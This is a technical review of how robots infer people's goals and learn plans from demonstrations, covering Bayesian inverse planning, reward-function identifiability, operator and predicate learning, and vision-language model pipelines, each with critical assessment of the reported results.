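Inverse planning assumes that the person has a goal, so Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals even when the person is only fidgeting. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka therefore propose a first step that uses how efficiently a sequence of actions reaches its final state to judge whether it has any goal. They tested the two steps with more than 140 people, and the sequences that people judged intentional also scored highly in the model. Efficiency is a poor test when the movement is itself the aim, as in a dance or a wave goodbye, and they exclude such actions.

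### Bad plans carried out well

The softmax rule treats a mistake as a random slip in a single action. People also make mistakes by carrying out a bad plan as intended. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled this second kind of mistake in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

One test uses a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems, in which each key opens only one door. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind more than one door. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze, and uses its only key on the first door in front of the blue gem. It can no longer reach any gem. A person watching would probably still say that it wanted the blue one.

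The model's agent doesn't plan all the way to its goal. It searches until it has examined a limited number of states, follows the partial plan to a promising state, and then plans again. The limit varies at random and averages 38 states in the main tests. During the search, the agent chooses which state to explore next with probability

$$P(s) \propto e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}, \qquad f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

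where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to the state, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and $\gamma$ controls the randomness. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, as in most of the tests, a state that looks one step better is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. So the agent's mistakes come less from chance than from stopping early and from a poor estimate of distance. In the maze, the estimate ignores locked doors, and a square just behind the first door looks like good progress towards the blue gem.

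To infer the goal, an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) runs this model many times in parallel:

1. It creates a set of hypotheses, usually ten for each possible goal. Each consists of a goal and a partial plan.
2. When the agent moves, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out or don't cover the agent's current state.
3. It raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted what happened and lowers the weight of the others.
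4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weakest. It can also bring back a discarded goal, or replan from the point where a hypothesis went wrong.

The probability of each goal is the combined weight of its hypotheses. SIPS assumes that the agent plans as it goes, so SIPS can also plan as it goes and never has to solve the whole maze for every gem in advance.

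In the run with the wasted key, SIPS identified the blue gem as the most likely goal when the agent turned towards the first door, slightly before the mistake, and its inference stayed the same afterwards. The researchers compared SIPS with two other methods. One of them, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, computes a complete policy for each goal beforehand and applies the softmax rule. It rated the red gem as more likely, even after the agent had used up its key elsewhere.

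The other method, plan recognition as planning, gives a goal less weight the more steps the agent has added to the shortest plan for reaching it. If the route so far adds three steps on the way to the blue gem and none on the way to the yellow one, blue gets about 5 percent as much weight as yellow. The method assumes that the agent can still reach every goal. Once the key was gone, it gave all three gems the same probability. In a second failed run, one gem was still within reach, and the method treated it as the only possible goal.

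Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked a small group of people (eight according to the main text, five according to the appendix) to guess the goals in ten runs, six of them with clumsy or failed plans. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average guess, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning. In one run, the agent turned back for a second key, and both the people and SIPS quickly switched their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. Inverse reinforcement learning was slower to switch, because random slips could also make an agent undo its last few moves.

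### Accuracy and cost

The researchers then measured accuracy in four domains. In Taxi, a cab carries a passenger across a small grid. In Block Words, lettered blocks are stacked to spell one of five words. Intrusion Detection involves attacks on up to ten computer servers, and the fourth domain is the maze with the gems. These are the results for imperfect plans after three-quarters of each run. Accuracy is the share of runs in which the true goal ranked first, and time is the average per observed step.

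| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Inverse reinforcement learning | Plan recognition as planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 330 s |

Inverse reinforcement learning did no better than chance in the maze and in Intrusion Detection, because it could not finish calculating its policies. A version that saw the test runs in advance did much better, but no real observer could use it.

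Plan recognition as planning was more accurate than SIPS in every domain, but took three to twelve times as long. SIPS was less accurate even though its own agent model generated the imperfect runs, with the same settings. The results therefore support SIPS as a faster method, but give no reason to think it is generally more accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues correctly reply that most of these domains don't allow irreversible failures, where SIPS has its advantage. The evidence on failed plans therefore comes from a small number of runs that the researchers designed to contain them. For those runs they also used more hypotheses and the extra replanning step, which they describe as hard to tune.

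Plans made by real people were a harder test than simulated ones. Five people each solved 15 maze problems and 15 Block Words problems, and SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 percent of cases in the maze and 73 percent in Block Words. The researchers say they recorded a person's actions once the goal was achieved, so this test probably contains no failed plans either.

A robot using this method would not need CERIL's second set of rules, which are written in reverse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe actions by their preconditions and effects, and they infer goals with the same general planner that predicts what a person will do. But their actions are moves on a grid or changes to a server, and none of the four domains involves the geometric problems that led Katz to reject this way of describing actions. They also treat each goal as final, with no smaller intentions inside it, and their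 experiments stop once the algorithm has identified the goal.

The list of possible goals also limits what an observer can infer. If the list contains only three gems, the observer can't infer that someone wants a key. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) drops the fixed list in Block Words and proposes goals from what the person has built so far. When someone puts an "i" on an "n", "pink" becomes a candidate. The next move puts a "t" on a "p", which doesn't help spell "pink", so the observer has to consider other words too. This lets an observer recognise goals that no programmer listed, but only ones the person is visibly pursuing, so it doesn't give a robot a task that nobody has shown it.

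Wen and Amado (2025), in *Goal Recognition via Variational Causality*, add causal strengths to the probability of a sequence. Their program learns to reach each goal by trial and error, then scores how promptly and consistently a state follows an action. They claim to beat existing methods in every domain, but in the Tower of Hanoi their average accuracy is 0.96, against 0.97 for another method. The tests cover 210 small problems, and none removes the causal scores to see whether they help. The word "causal" also overstates what the scores show, because they measure timing and frequency in the practice runs, and the "intervention" changes entries in a table of scores.

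### Recovering a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is usually broader than the version in these comparisons. It is used to recover a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. A goal is the special case in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. A full reward function can also represent trade-offs, such as how much extra walking is worthwhile to avoid dropping a drive.

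Once a robot has a reward function, it can look for the behaviour that gets the most reward in a different place and with a different body. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this as one reason to learn a reward function instead of copying a policy. Their other reasons are that the robot may have to do better than the demonstrator and that people may need to inspect what it has learned.

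At the hard-drive dock, the reward might be minus one point for every minute that a faulty drive stays in a slot. A robot that maximised this reward would discard both drives if two lights were red, and do nothing if none were. CERIL would discard one drive in either case. However, a reward of one point for putting a single faulty drive in the bin fits the demonstration equally well. The teacher would have to service a dock with two faulty drives before the robot could tell the rewards apart.

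Demonstrations in varied settings can remove this kind of ambiguity if the teacher acts perfectly. The softmax rule can allow for random mistakes, but repeated mistakes are harder to handle. For example, a teacher might always forget to close the drawer. The robot assumes that someone who wanted it closed would leave it open 20 percent of the time, and that someone who wanted it open would do so 80 percent of the time. If both wishes start out equally likely, then after five demonstrations the robot considers it $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as likely that the teacher wants the drawer open, and more demonstrations of the same kind make it more certain.

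### Wanting and planning

To correct for the forgotten drawer, the robot would have to learn how the teacher plans as well as what the teacher wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can never separate the two. They treat a person as a pair: a reward function $R$, and a planner $p$ that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly has to find a pair that satisfies

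$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs do. All of these explain why a technician always discards faulty drives:

| What the technician wants | How the technician plans |
|---|---|
| Faulty drives out of the dock | Chooses the best action |
| Faulty drives left in the dock | Chooses the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward |
| To perform exactly these actions | Takes the most rewarding action at each moment |

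The softmax rule has the same problem. If $\beta$ and every cost change sign, each action keeps its old probability. Someone who is trying to reach the bin and someone who is trying to avoid it but favours the worst actions behave the same way in every dock, so further observation can't distinguish them.

A wrong guess about the reward function can lead to a large loss. If a robot can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half of the largest possible loss.

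Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. If the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour has 10,000 bits, a slightly longer one could run that planner on that reward and label the resulting policy a habit with no reward. The habit explanation is therefore always close to the shortest possible length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Both results assume that the programming language can express these operations briefly.

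They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their reason is that a realistic account of human planning has to include many details, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate or wine. But those details also affect behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour must include them. The sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. In that case, the habit explanation would need that whole program plus the extra label. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so even ten bits would make the habit explanation 1,024 times less likely.

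Physicists face a similar problem, which might suggest that the argument rules out too much. They divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they could always write a "law" that lists everything that happened, but they still trust simplicity to lead them to better laws. I would not expect simplicity to rule out the reversed signs, though, because it can't favour either rule in a language that expresses "choose the lowest" as briefly as "choose the highest".

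This matters when a robot has to act on the reward, but hardly matters for prediction, since all the pairs in the table predict that the technician will discard the next faulty drive. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly says that people can attribute preferences to someone in order to satisfy them, and not just to predict behaviour better.

### Assumptions behind the simplest explanation

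People routinely agree about what someone wanted and where that person went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. Inverse planning works because researchers build in such assumptions. Baker and colleagues assume that $\beta$ is positive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that an agent wants a gem and that it searches towards states that look closer to its goal. Without the assumption that it wants a gem, they could not rule out that the agent that wasted its key wanted to make the blue gem unreachable and succeeded completely.

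These assumptions are reasonable for a technician teaching a robot, because the technician has no motive to do the job as badly as possible. The identifiability result is therefore a weak objection to inferring goals at a hard-drive dock, but a much stronger one to inferring a person's values from everything they do, because people disagree about which of those actions are mistakes.

The result doesn't apply directly to CERIL's parsimony criteria, which count intentions or parameters, not program length. But those criteria also depend on assumptions that they provide no way to test. CERIL can prefer the explanation with the fewest intentions because its knowledge base excludes every explanation in which the teacher makes a mistake. Suppose the teacher presses switch two by mistake, then presses switch one. CERIL explains both presses as intentional, and the robot copies both.

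A Bayesian observer could treat the first press as a slip, depending on the error rate it assumed. If one teacher in a hundred wanted switch two off as well, and one in twenty pressed it by accident, a slip would be five times as likely as a deliberate press. If accidents happened only once in a thousand demonstrations, a deliberate press would be ten times as likely as a slip. The lower rate suits SMILE, where the teacher can undo a mistaken press, but a robot watching someone work at a real dock would need a higher one.

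## Learning causal knowledge from demonstrations

For CERIL and the inverse planning programs, a programmer specified what each action does. A robot could instead learn some of this from demonstrations. Most systems that try to do so learn operators, which describe what must be true before an action and what the action changes. Katz avoided such descriptions because lists of facts can't easily express geometry. The newer systems use the lists only to decide what to do next, and a separate program or network handles the geometry.

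### Three removals of a drive

A common way to learn operators has three steps:

1. Compare the facts before and after each recorded action. The facts that changed are the action's effects.
2. Replace the names of particular objects with variables, then group the actions that have the same effects. Taking drive one out of slot one and taking drive two out of slot two both become taking drive $d$ out of slot $s$.
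3. For each group, keep as preconditions the facts that were true before every action in it.

If $s_i$ is the set of facts before the $i$-th of $n$ actions in a group, the last step is

$$\text{preconditions} = s_1 \cap s_2 \cap \dots \cap s_n$$

Suppose a robot records a teacher removing three drives. Each removal ends with a drive in the gripper and an empty slot, so all three removals belong to one group.

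| Fact before the removal | Drive one | Drive two | Drive three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive is in its slot | True | True | True |
| The gripper is empty | True | True | True |
| The drawer is open | True | True | True |
| The slot's switch is off | True | True | True |
| Slot four is empty | True | True | True |
| The discard bin is empty | True | False | False |
| The table is empty | True | True | False |

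After one removal, the robot has to keep all seven facts as preconditions. On the second removal, it can drop the requirement that the bin be empty, because drive one is now in it. It keeps the requirement that the table be empty until the third removal, when a spare drive is lying there.

If the robot had stopped after two examples and then encountered a dock with a spare on the table, its planner would have found no plan or made the robot clear the table before touching the dock. This unnecessary step would resemble over-imitation, although no teacher had demonstrated it.

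After three examples, the robot still treats "slot four is empty" as a precondition for removal, and the recordings don't distinguish this from "the slot's switch is off". The robot would need to see a successful removal with slot four full, or a failed one with the switch on.

If a learner keeps only the facts that are true in every example, an irrelevant fact that is true in a fraction $p$ of scenes survives $n$ independent examples with probability $p^n$. With 20 irrelevant facts, each true in half of all scenes, about ten would survive one example, two or three would survive three, and probably none would survive ten. But a fact true in 95 percent of scenes has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten examples.

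One demonstration is enough for CERIL because its programmers had already excluded the table and slot four from its rules. A robot that had to learn the rules from the same recording would have no basis for excluding those details.

Agostini and colleagues' box-moving robot had the opposite problem, because its rules started with too few conditions.

### Discarding coincidences

*From Real World to Logic and Back* (2024) describes a remedy that doesn't require more examples. Its system drops a precondition if it involves none of the objects the action changes and no demonstration ever changes it. This rule would eliminate the condition on slot four if the slot stayed empty in every demonstration. But it could also eliminate a condition that matters. For example, a drawer may open only because the dock is fixed to the table, but the rule would drop that condition because it doesn't involve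 the drawer and never changes.

*InterPreT* (2024) takes some preconditions from what a person tells the robot and keeps the rest to a minimum. *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning* (2021) uses cases in which an action had a different result. It avoids preconditions that often hold when the expected effects don't follow, then estimates how likely the effects are when the preconditions hold. If the preconditions held 20 times and the drive came out 18 of those times, the estimate is 0.9. But demonstrations of a job done well contain few failures to base such estimates on.

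Intersection can also discard too much. Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, assume that each set of effects has exactly one set of preconditions. Suppose a drive can come out safely if either its switch is off or the whole dock is unplugged. If the demonstrations include both cases, neither fact is true in all of them, so the robot keeps neither and may pull out a drive while the power is on.

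### Changing the scene

One way to find out whether a fact matters is to change it and see what happens. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) applied this idea to a robot carrying a pepper shaker across a table. Each demonstrator moved the robot's arm by hand in one of three styles. Careful demonstrators avoided every object, normal ones avoided only glasses, and aggressive ones took the shortest path.

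For each style, the researchers recorded ten paths in each of 20 scenes. Some paths deliberately broke the demonstrator's own rule, and every path had a label, valid or invalid. A neural network learned to predict the label from a picture of the table and the shape of the path. The researchers then added an object to the picture and measured the average probability that the network would accept a random path:

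| Added object | Careful | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Bowl | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Plate | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Cutlery | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Glass | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Adding any object made the network for the careful style reject more paths, but only a glass affected the network for the normal style, which matches the rules the researchers had assigned to the demonstrators. The network's predictions were 72 percent accurate with one training path per scene and 99 percent with nine, better than an inverse reinforcement learning baseline. The network could also correct an unacceptable path among objects it had never seen, succeeding 75 percent of the time in the careful style and 95 percent in the normal one. Although these situations were new, the robot always had to carry the shaker between the same two points.

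The researchers changed the network's input image, so the results show what the network relies on. If the normal demonstrators had only encountered glasses on plates, the network might have learned to avoid plates, and plates would have appeared as a cause in the same test. Angelov and colleagues could check the results because they had chosen the demonstrators' rules. If the rules were unknown, someone would have to put a plate on the real table and ask for another demonstration.

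### A program from one demonstration

Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *From explanation to synthesis*, used a single demonstration to find a short program that would reproduce the recorded movements. This is a narrower goal than learning the conditions and effects of actions. Their robot had to visit four coloured blocks and a rubber duck in a fixed order, turn back at the duck, and repeat the tour.

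They assumed that every movement heads for a target pose, slowing as it gets closer, and that a program consists of loops, there-and-back sequences and plain sequences. To find likely targets, they first used behavioural cloning to train a network on 1,700 pairs of images and velocities to predict the robot's movements. They then checked which parts of each image most affected the network's predictions.

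The system found five targets and turned the long list of visits into a loop that runs six times and contains a there-and-back tour. Other networks learned to locate each target in a new image by training on 3,200 artificial pictures, made by cutting the objects out of the demonstration and pasting them elsewhere.

When the researchers rearranged the blocks, the robot still visited them in the original order, while the cloned network failed. That is weak evidence against cloning, because this network had no memory and couldn't do the original task either. A policy that could remember which blocks it had visited would have been a fairer comparison.

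The program also leaves open why the demonstrator turned back. It turns back at a fixed place in its list of targets, whether or not it sees a duck there. This happens to be correct, because the hand-written program that produced the demonstration also went by position. But a teacher who turned back because of the duck would have produced the same recording, and the two explanations lead to different tours if someone moves the duck to third place.

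In a second test, the robot moved blocks from one tower to another. The system found a sequence of 15 different movements and no loop, because it treated placing a block at each height as a separate action. *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction* (2017) describes an earlier system that found a program for each of 300 simulated tower-building demonstrations, but its designers had supplied the actions "pick" and "place".

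A person can easily edit such a program, for example to make the robot visit the blocks in another order. Although the robot then does a new task, the person has to work out the plan. Planning operators avoid this because a planner can combine them by itself once it has a goal.

### Finding the facts worth tracking

A robot can't learn "the gripper is empty" as a precondition unless it already tracks whether the gripper is empty. Programmers usually choose by hand which facts, or predicates, the robot tracks.

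In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) supplied only the predicates needed to state goals, such as one block being on another. Their program generates 200 candidate predicates from a simple grammar, then repeatedly adds whichever one most reduces the estimated planning time.

In a block-stacking task, the planner first assumes that it can stack a block without picking it up. A new "holding" predicate corrects this, but the planner still tries to take a block from underneath another. The program fixes this by adding a "nothing above" predicate, and finally adds "hand empty", which stops the planner from picking up two blocks at once.

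The researchers tested this in four simulated domains, on tasks with more objects and harder goals than those in the 50 to 200 demonstrations. The system solved between 96.8 and 100 percent of the tasks with the learned predicates, about the same as with predicates designed by hand, and between 0 and 39.6 percent with the goal predicates alone. Policies cloned from the same demonstrations generally did far worse than the system with learned predicates, although they received the goal as an input. They improved with about ten times as much data.

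This is a stronger comparison than Burke and colleagues', but the planner could also check its plans in an exact simulator. The demonstrations came from another planner that used hand-designed predicates, so a programmer had to write the knowledge once before the robot could learn it.

In a task where the robot moves blocks onto target areas, the program learned that it could pick up a block only if the block wasn't already on a target. This precondition made planning faster, and Silver and colleagues call it sensible because there is no point in moving such a block. But it reflects a coincidence in the demonstrations, where nobody needed to pick up a block that was already on a target. Nothing physically prevents the robot from doing so. If a new goal required moving a block from one target to another, the precondition would probably rule out the only plan.

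### Learning the movements as well

Silver and colleagues gave their robot its basic actions, whereas Keller and colleagues' system learns these too, from up to 300 demonstrations. It receives the exact position and other features of every object, but no predicates, operators or skills.

It finds candidate predicates by looking for relations that stay the same for a while. For example, a cup on a tray keeps roughly the same position relative to the tray, and these positions form a cluster. The system then chooses the set of predicates $P$ that maximises

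$$\sum_{\tau} |\psi(P,\tau)| - \alpha\,|\Sigma(P)|$$

where $|\psi(P,\tau)|$ is the number of distinct stages into which the predicates divide demonstration $\tau$, $|\Sigma(P)|$ is the number of operators they produce, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each operator. Short stages make the movements easier to learn, but too many operators would each describe only one or two demonstrations. Suppose one set of predicates divides ten demonstrations into four stages each and needs four operators, while another divides them into five stages each and needs 15. With $\alpha = 1$, the first scores 36 and the second 35, so the system chooses the first.

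The demonstrated plans must also be the shortest ones the learned operators allow. In one task, the robot must open a box before putting painted blocks inside. Without a predicate for the open lid, the planner would find a shorter plan that skipped opening the box, so the system would reject that set of predicates.

The system then trains a separate policy for each operator by behavioural cloning on the matching stages of the demonstrations. Each policy receives only the features relevant to its operator, such as the position of a cup relative to the tray. Planning determines the order of the movements learned by cloning.

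Keller and colleagues compared this planning version with one in which a neural network chose the next skill from the current state and the goal. They tested both on three simulated tasks: building a bridge, pouring tea and painting blocks. The first tests used new starting positions, the next added new goals, and the last also included more objects than the demonstrations had contained. With 300 demonstrations, the planning version had a high success rate in every test, while the version that chose skills with a neural network failed to generalise to new goals or more objects.

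That is good evidence that the planner caused the difference. Some of the tests also used new tasks, such as colour combinations that nobody had demonstrated, though each part of the combination was familiar and the robot received the goal in advance. Keller and colleagues used no physical robot, but *Symskill* (2025), which also learns predicates, operators and movements from demonstrations, includes a real-world experiment.

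### Six demonstrations on a real robot

In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) needed only six demonstrations for one real task and ten for another. A person photographed each task from their own point of view, and Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, later had to plan for related tasks. The robot already had skills such as picking up objects, wiping, and dumping out a bin, as well as a few predicates for stating goals.

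The remaining predicates come from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. Given the photographs, the model generates candidate predicates, often more than 100, including synonyms and opposites. It then labels each one true or false for each photograph. An adapted version of Silver and colleagues' search keeps the few that help with planning, such as whether an object is on the floor or whether it is an eraser.

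If the system kept only facts that were true in every example, one error by the model would eliminate a true precondition. For their simulated tasks, Athalye and colleagues instead keep any fact that holds in at least 80 percent of the examples. "Gripper empty" then stays even if the model misclassifies an empty gripper as full in one example out of ten. But "table empty" also stays if the table was full in only one of the ten, so it takes more counterexamples to rule out a coincidence. For the real tasks, they used the strict rule that a fact must hold in every example. The system also drops facts about objects that the action doesn't involve, which removes many coincidences.

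The comparison was with a vision-language model that saw the same demonstrations and wrote a plan directly. Each test had three starting scenes, and success meant producing a correct plan:

| Test | Cleaning, learned operators | Cleaning, direct plan | Juice, learned operators | Juice, direct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Different room | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
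| First "novel goal" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second "novel goal" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the learned operators, 25 of 30 plans were correct, compared with 16 of 30 for direct planning. The cleaning goals were new tasks. In one, the robot had to tip an eraser out of a bin, wipe a table and put the eraser back, although the demonstrations had shown only parts of this. In the juice tests, the goal was still to make juice, but the cups and fruit started in different places or states, so these were new situations, despite their label. On the new tasks alone, all six plans were correct with the learned operators, compared with three of six for direct planning, which is encouraging but rests on very few trials.

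The simulated tests add some support. After separate demonstrations of burgers with a cooked patty and burgers with lettuce, the robot had to make burgers with both. In about half of the burger tests, it also started with something in its gripper, which never happened in the demonstrations. The direct planner tried to pick up another item. The other system had learned that the gripper must be empty, so its planner put the first item down. CERIL handled the same problem with a recipe that a programmer had written for a full gripper.

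One simulated test provides little evidence of generalisation. The robot had to boil water on a different burner, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that replaying the demonstrated plan would have worked. The direct planner did about as well on this test. None of the comparisons included a policy trained by behavioural cloning.

All the failures on the real tasks occurred because the vision-language model got a fact about the new scene wrong. It couldn't reliably detect whether a cup was under the right valve of the juicer, so the researchers marked the areas on the table. A person also has to describe every relevant object before each new task. Much of the knowledge that programmers wrote for CERIL therefore comes from the programmed skills and the model's earlier training here, and the six demonstrations supply only the rest.

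### Work in 2026

Hand-written predicates are still in use. *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning* (2026) lists its reliance on them as a limitation and suggests Athalye and colleagues' method as a replacement.

*STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns predicates and operators together from pairs of images taken before and after an action, with only a label for the action. It can then plan from a new starting image to a new goal image. However, its operators have no variables for objects, so what it learns about removing drive one should not carry over to drive two.

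*TANDEM* (2026) combines written and learned knowledge. Its robot starts with predicates and operators for picking up and placing objects, and people provide demonstrations only when these are not enough. For example, a robot that can only pick and place objects cannot open a closed box, and it may have no predicate for whether the lid is open.

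## Vision-language models that turn demonstrations into plans

Athalye and colleagues used a vision-language model to label facts in photographs, and a separate planner decided what the robot should do. Other researchers give the model the whole demonstration and have it write the robot's plan or program. They don't need a hand-written knowledge base, because the model's training on text and images covers what drawers, bins and warning lights are usually for.

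*Demo2Code* (Wang, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, uses large language models to condense demonstrations into a short specification and then expand it into robot code. *FMimic* (2025) points out that most such systems rely on movements programmed or trained in advance. The model chooses the steps, and the robot carries them out using these existing skills.

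### From a video to a list of steps

SeeDo, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *VLM See, Robot Do* (2024), shows the whole process. For example, a person might pick up a toy chili and drop it in a white bowl.

1. A hand detector measures the hand's speed throughout the video. Hands usually slow down to pick something up or put it down, so SeeDo keeps the frames where the speed reaches a low point. OpenAI's GPT-4o then discards any frames in which the hand isn't handling an object.
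2. GPT-4o lists the objects, a second network locates them in the first frame, and a third follows them through the video. SeeDo draws each object's outline and number on the key frames, which helps GPT-4o tell similar objects apart.
3. GPT-4o answers a series of questions about the key frames. Which object is the person picking up? Which other object can serve as a reference point? Where does the first object go relative to the second?
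4. The answers become a line of the plan, "drop red chili in the white bowl".
5. A language model turns each line into code that calls existing functions for picking and placing. The robot's camera supplies the current positions of the chili and the bowl.

The researchers tested SeeDo on 107 videos of people sorting toy vegetables, sorting clothes and stacking wooden blocks. These are the percentages of plans that matched every step of the video in the right order:

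| Method | Vegetables | Clothes | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeDo | 60.5% | 26.7% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o, first and last frames only | 39.5% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole video | 39.5% | 16.7% | 0% |
| SeeDo with 16 evenly spaced frames | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows how much the choice of frames matters, since evenly spaced frames can miss the moment when the hand grasps or releases something. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026) uses a newer model to choose them. The model receives two frames from each second of video and returns the numbers of the important ones.

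Most of SeeDo's mistakes were perception errors. It got a spatial relation wrong in 64 percent of the block videos and confused objects in 21 percent. In 18 percent, the plan had the wrong number or order of steps. These scores don't include failures during execution. For example, the real arm often released blocks from too high, and they bounced.

### Transcripts and explanations

SeeDo's strictest score rewards an accurate record of what the teacher did and in what order. An explanation must also identify what the teacher's choices depended on.

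Suppose a teacher at the hard-drive dock discards drive two, which has a red light beside it. "Put drive two in the bin" and "remove the drive beside the red light and put it in the bin" both describe the video correctly, but only the second works if drive three is faulty the next day.

Some transcripts carry over to new scenes. "Drop red chili in the white bowl" still works after someone moves the bowl, because it refers to the bowl rather than a point on the table. But SeeDo's questions cover only the object in the hand and its destination, so they leave out the red light.

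Other systems can represent such conditions. *Video-to-BT* (2025) turns videos of assembly work into behaviour trees, which combine actions with checks on the scene. At the dock, a tree could check whether any light is red and skip the removal if none is. People review the list of subtasks and constraints that *Video-to-BT* produces, and then the finished tree.

*KnowDemo* (2026) uses a vision-language model to separate the conditions a task requires from details of the demonstration and from acceptable variations. For the dock, the model should list the red light as required and slot two as a detail. If it reverses the two, the later checks won't catch the mistake, because they test the robot's movements against the conditions the model inferred. *KnowDemo* acknowledges that these checks can't establish whether the inferred conditions capture the intended task.

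### A program instead of a list

*RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that writes code, runs it and revises it. The agent receives one video of a person and a sentence describing the task. Most of the tasks involve moving objects without grasping them. To pick up a cereal box, for instance, the robot presses on the box to slide it, pushes it and flips it before grasping it.

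SeeDo needs a library of existing skills, but RAPID writes its own:

1. It divides the video into phases and infers a subgoal and a success test for each.
2. It reconstructs the scene in a physics simulator, then makes variants by altering the scene. The agent writes filters to remove variants that are physically impossible or don't fit the task.
3. For each phase, it writes a skill, runs it in these scenes and revises the code when it fails.
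4. It infers the overall goal, joins the skills into one program, and tests and revises that program in the same way.

The skill for flipping an object contains no fixed path for the arm. It specifies the roles involved (an object, a surface under it, a fixture to flip it against and the robot's tool), the required angle, and a cost for any candidate movement:

$$J = J^{\text{final}} + \lambda J^{\text{progress}}$$

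The first term penalises a wrong final angle, a gap between the object and the fixture, and any remaining speed. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, encourages rotation along the way and discourages backtracking. The robot tries many movements in the simulator and gradually concentrates on those with the lowest cost.

The program also uses the result of each step to calculate how far the next one should go. Suppose the box has to end up 30 centimetres along the fixture. If the flip leaves it at the 18-centimetre mark, the next step slides it 12 centimetres. If a heavier box ends up at 21 centimetres, the step slides it 9, whereas a transcript with the instruction "slide 12 centimetres" would overshoot by 3.

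In a new scene, the program stays the same and the agent only has to assign objects to roles, which takes a few seconds. Liu and colleagues tested RAPID on eight tasks without an initial grasp, in simulation and on a real arm, and on tasks from LIBERO-PRO. They report that it outperformed the baselines in simulation and handled changes in the objects' position, shape and material. These changes create new situations, but each program is still meant for tasks with similar objectives.

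RAPID's program represents why the robot should slide the box 9 centimetres, but at the dock it would also need to represent why the teacher chose drive two. A person who accompanies the demonstration with the instruction "remove the faulty drive" has already supplied most of that explanation. If the instruction is only "remove the drive", the agent has to notice the light and judge that it matters.

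RAPID's simulated tests can't settle that question, because the agent also writes the success tests. If the agent concluded that the goal was to empty slot two, a program that always empties slot two would pass in every variant, including those with the red light at slot three. The tests can expose a bad movement or a badly joined sequence, but not a misunderstanding by the agent that affects both the program and the test.

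A demonstration can also be artificial. In *V2-STRep* (2026), one model generates a video from an image and an instruction, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra infers a reusable description of the task from the video. The video has no demonstrator whose intention could be inferred, and the goal comes from the instruction instead.

### Replacing the objects

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, built a benchmark in which the robot's scene differs more and more from the one in the video. In their main example, a person makes tea with a tea bag:

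| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot should reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects and layout | The movement |
| L1 | Tea bag in another place | The final state of the objects |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves | The task of making tea |
| L3 | Matcha powder and no tea leaves | The purpose, by mixing instead of steeping |

The data cover more than 50 tasks and over 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings. The researchers tested nine models in 15 trained versions. Performance was stable from L0 to L2 but fell sharply at L3. On tasks missing from the training data, every model succeeded less than 13 percent of the time without further training, even though the robot received a video of a person doing each task. Ten paired demonstrations then improved the results considerably.

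Zhou and colleagues conclude that functional substitution, achieving the same purpose with a different kind of object, is the decisive barrier to imitating intentions. The benchmark shows that these models can't make such substitutions reliably, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to infer the intention. Some models received a written caption instead of the video. The captions stated the purpose, the layout and the steps, yet these models did worse than those that received the video. A model can be told the purpose and still not produce the movements needed to mix powder.

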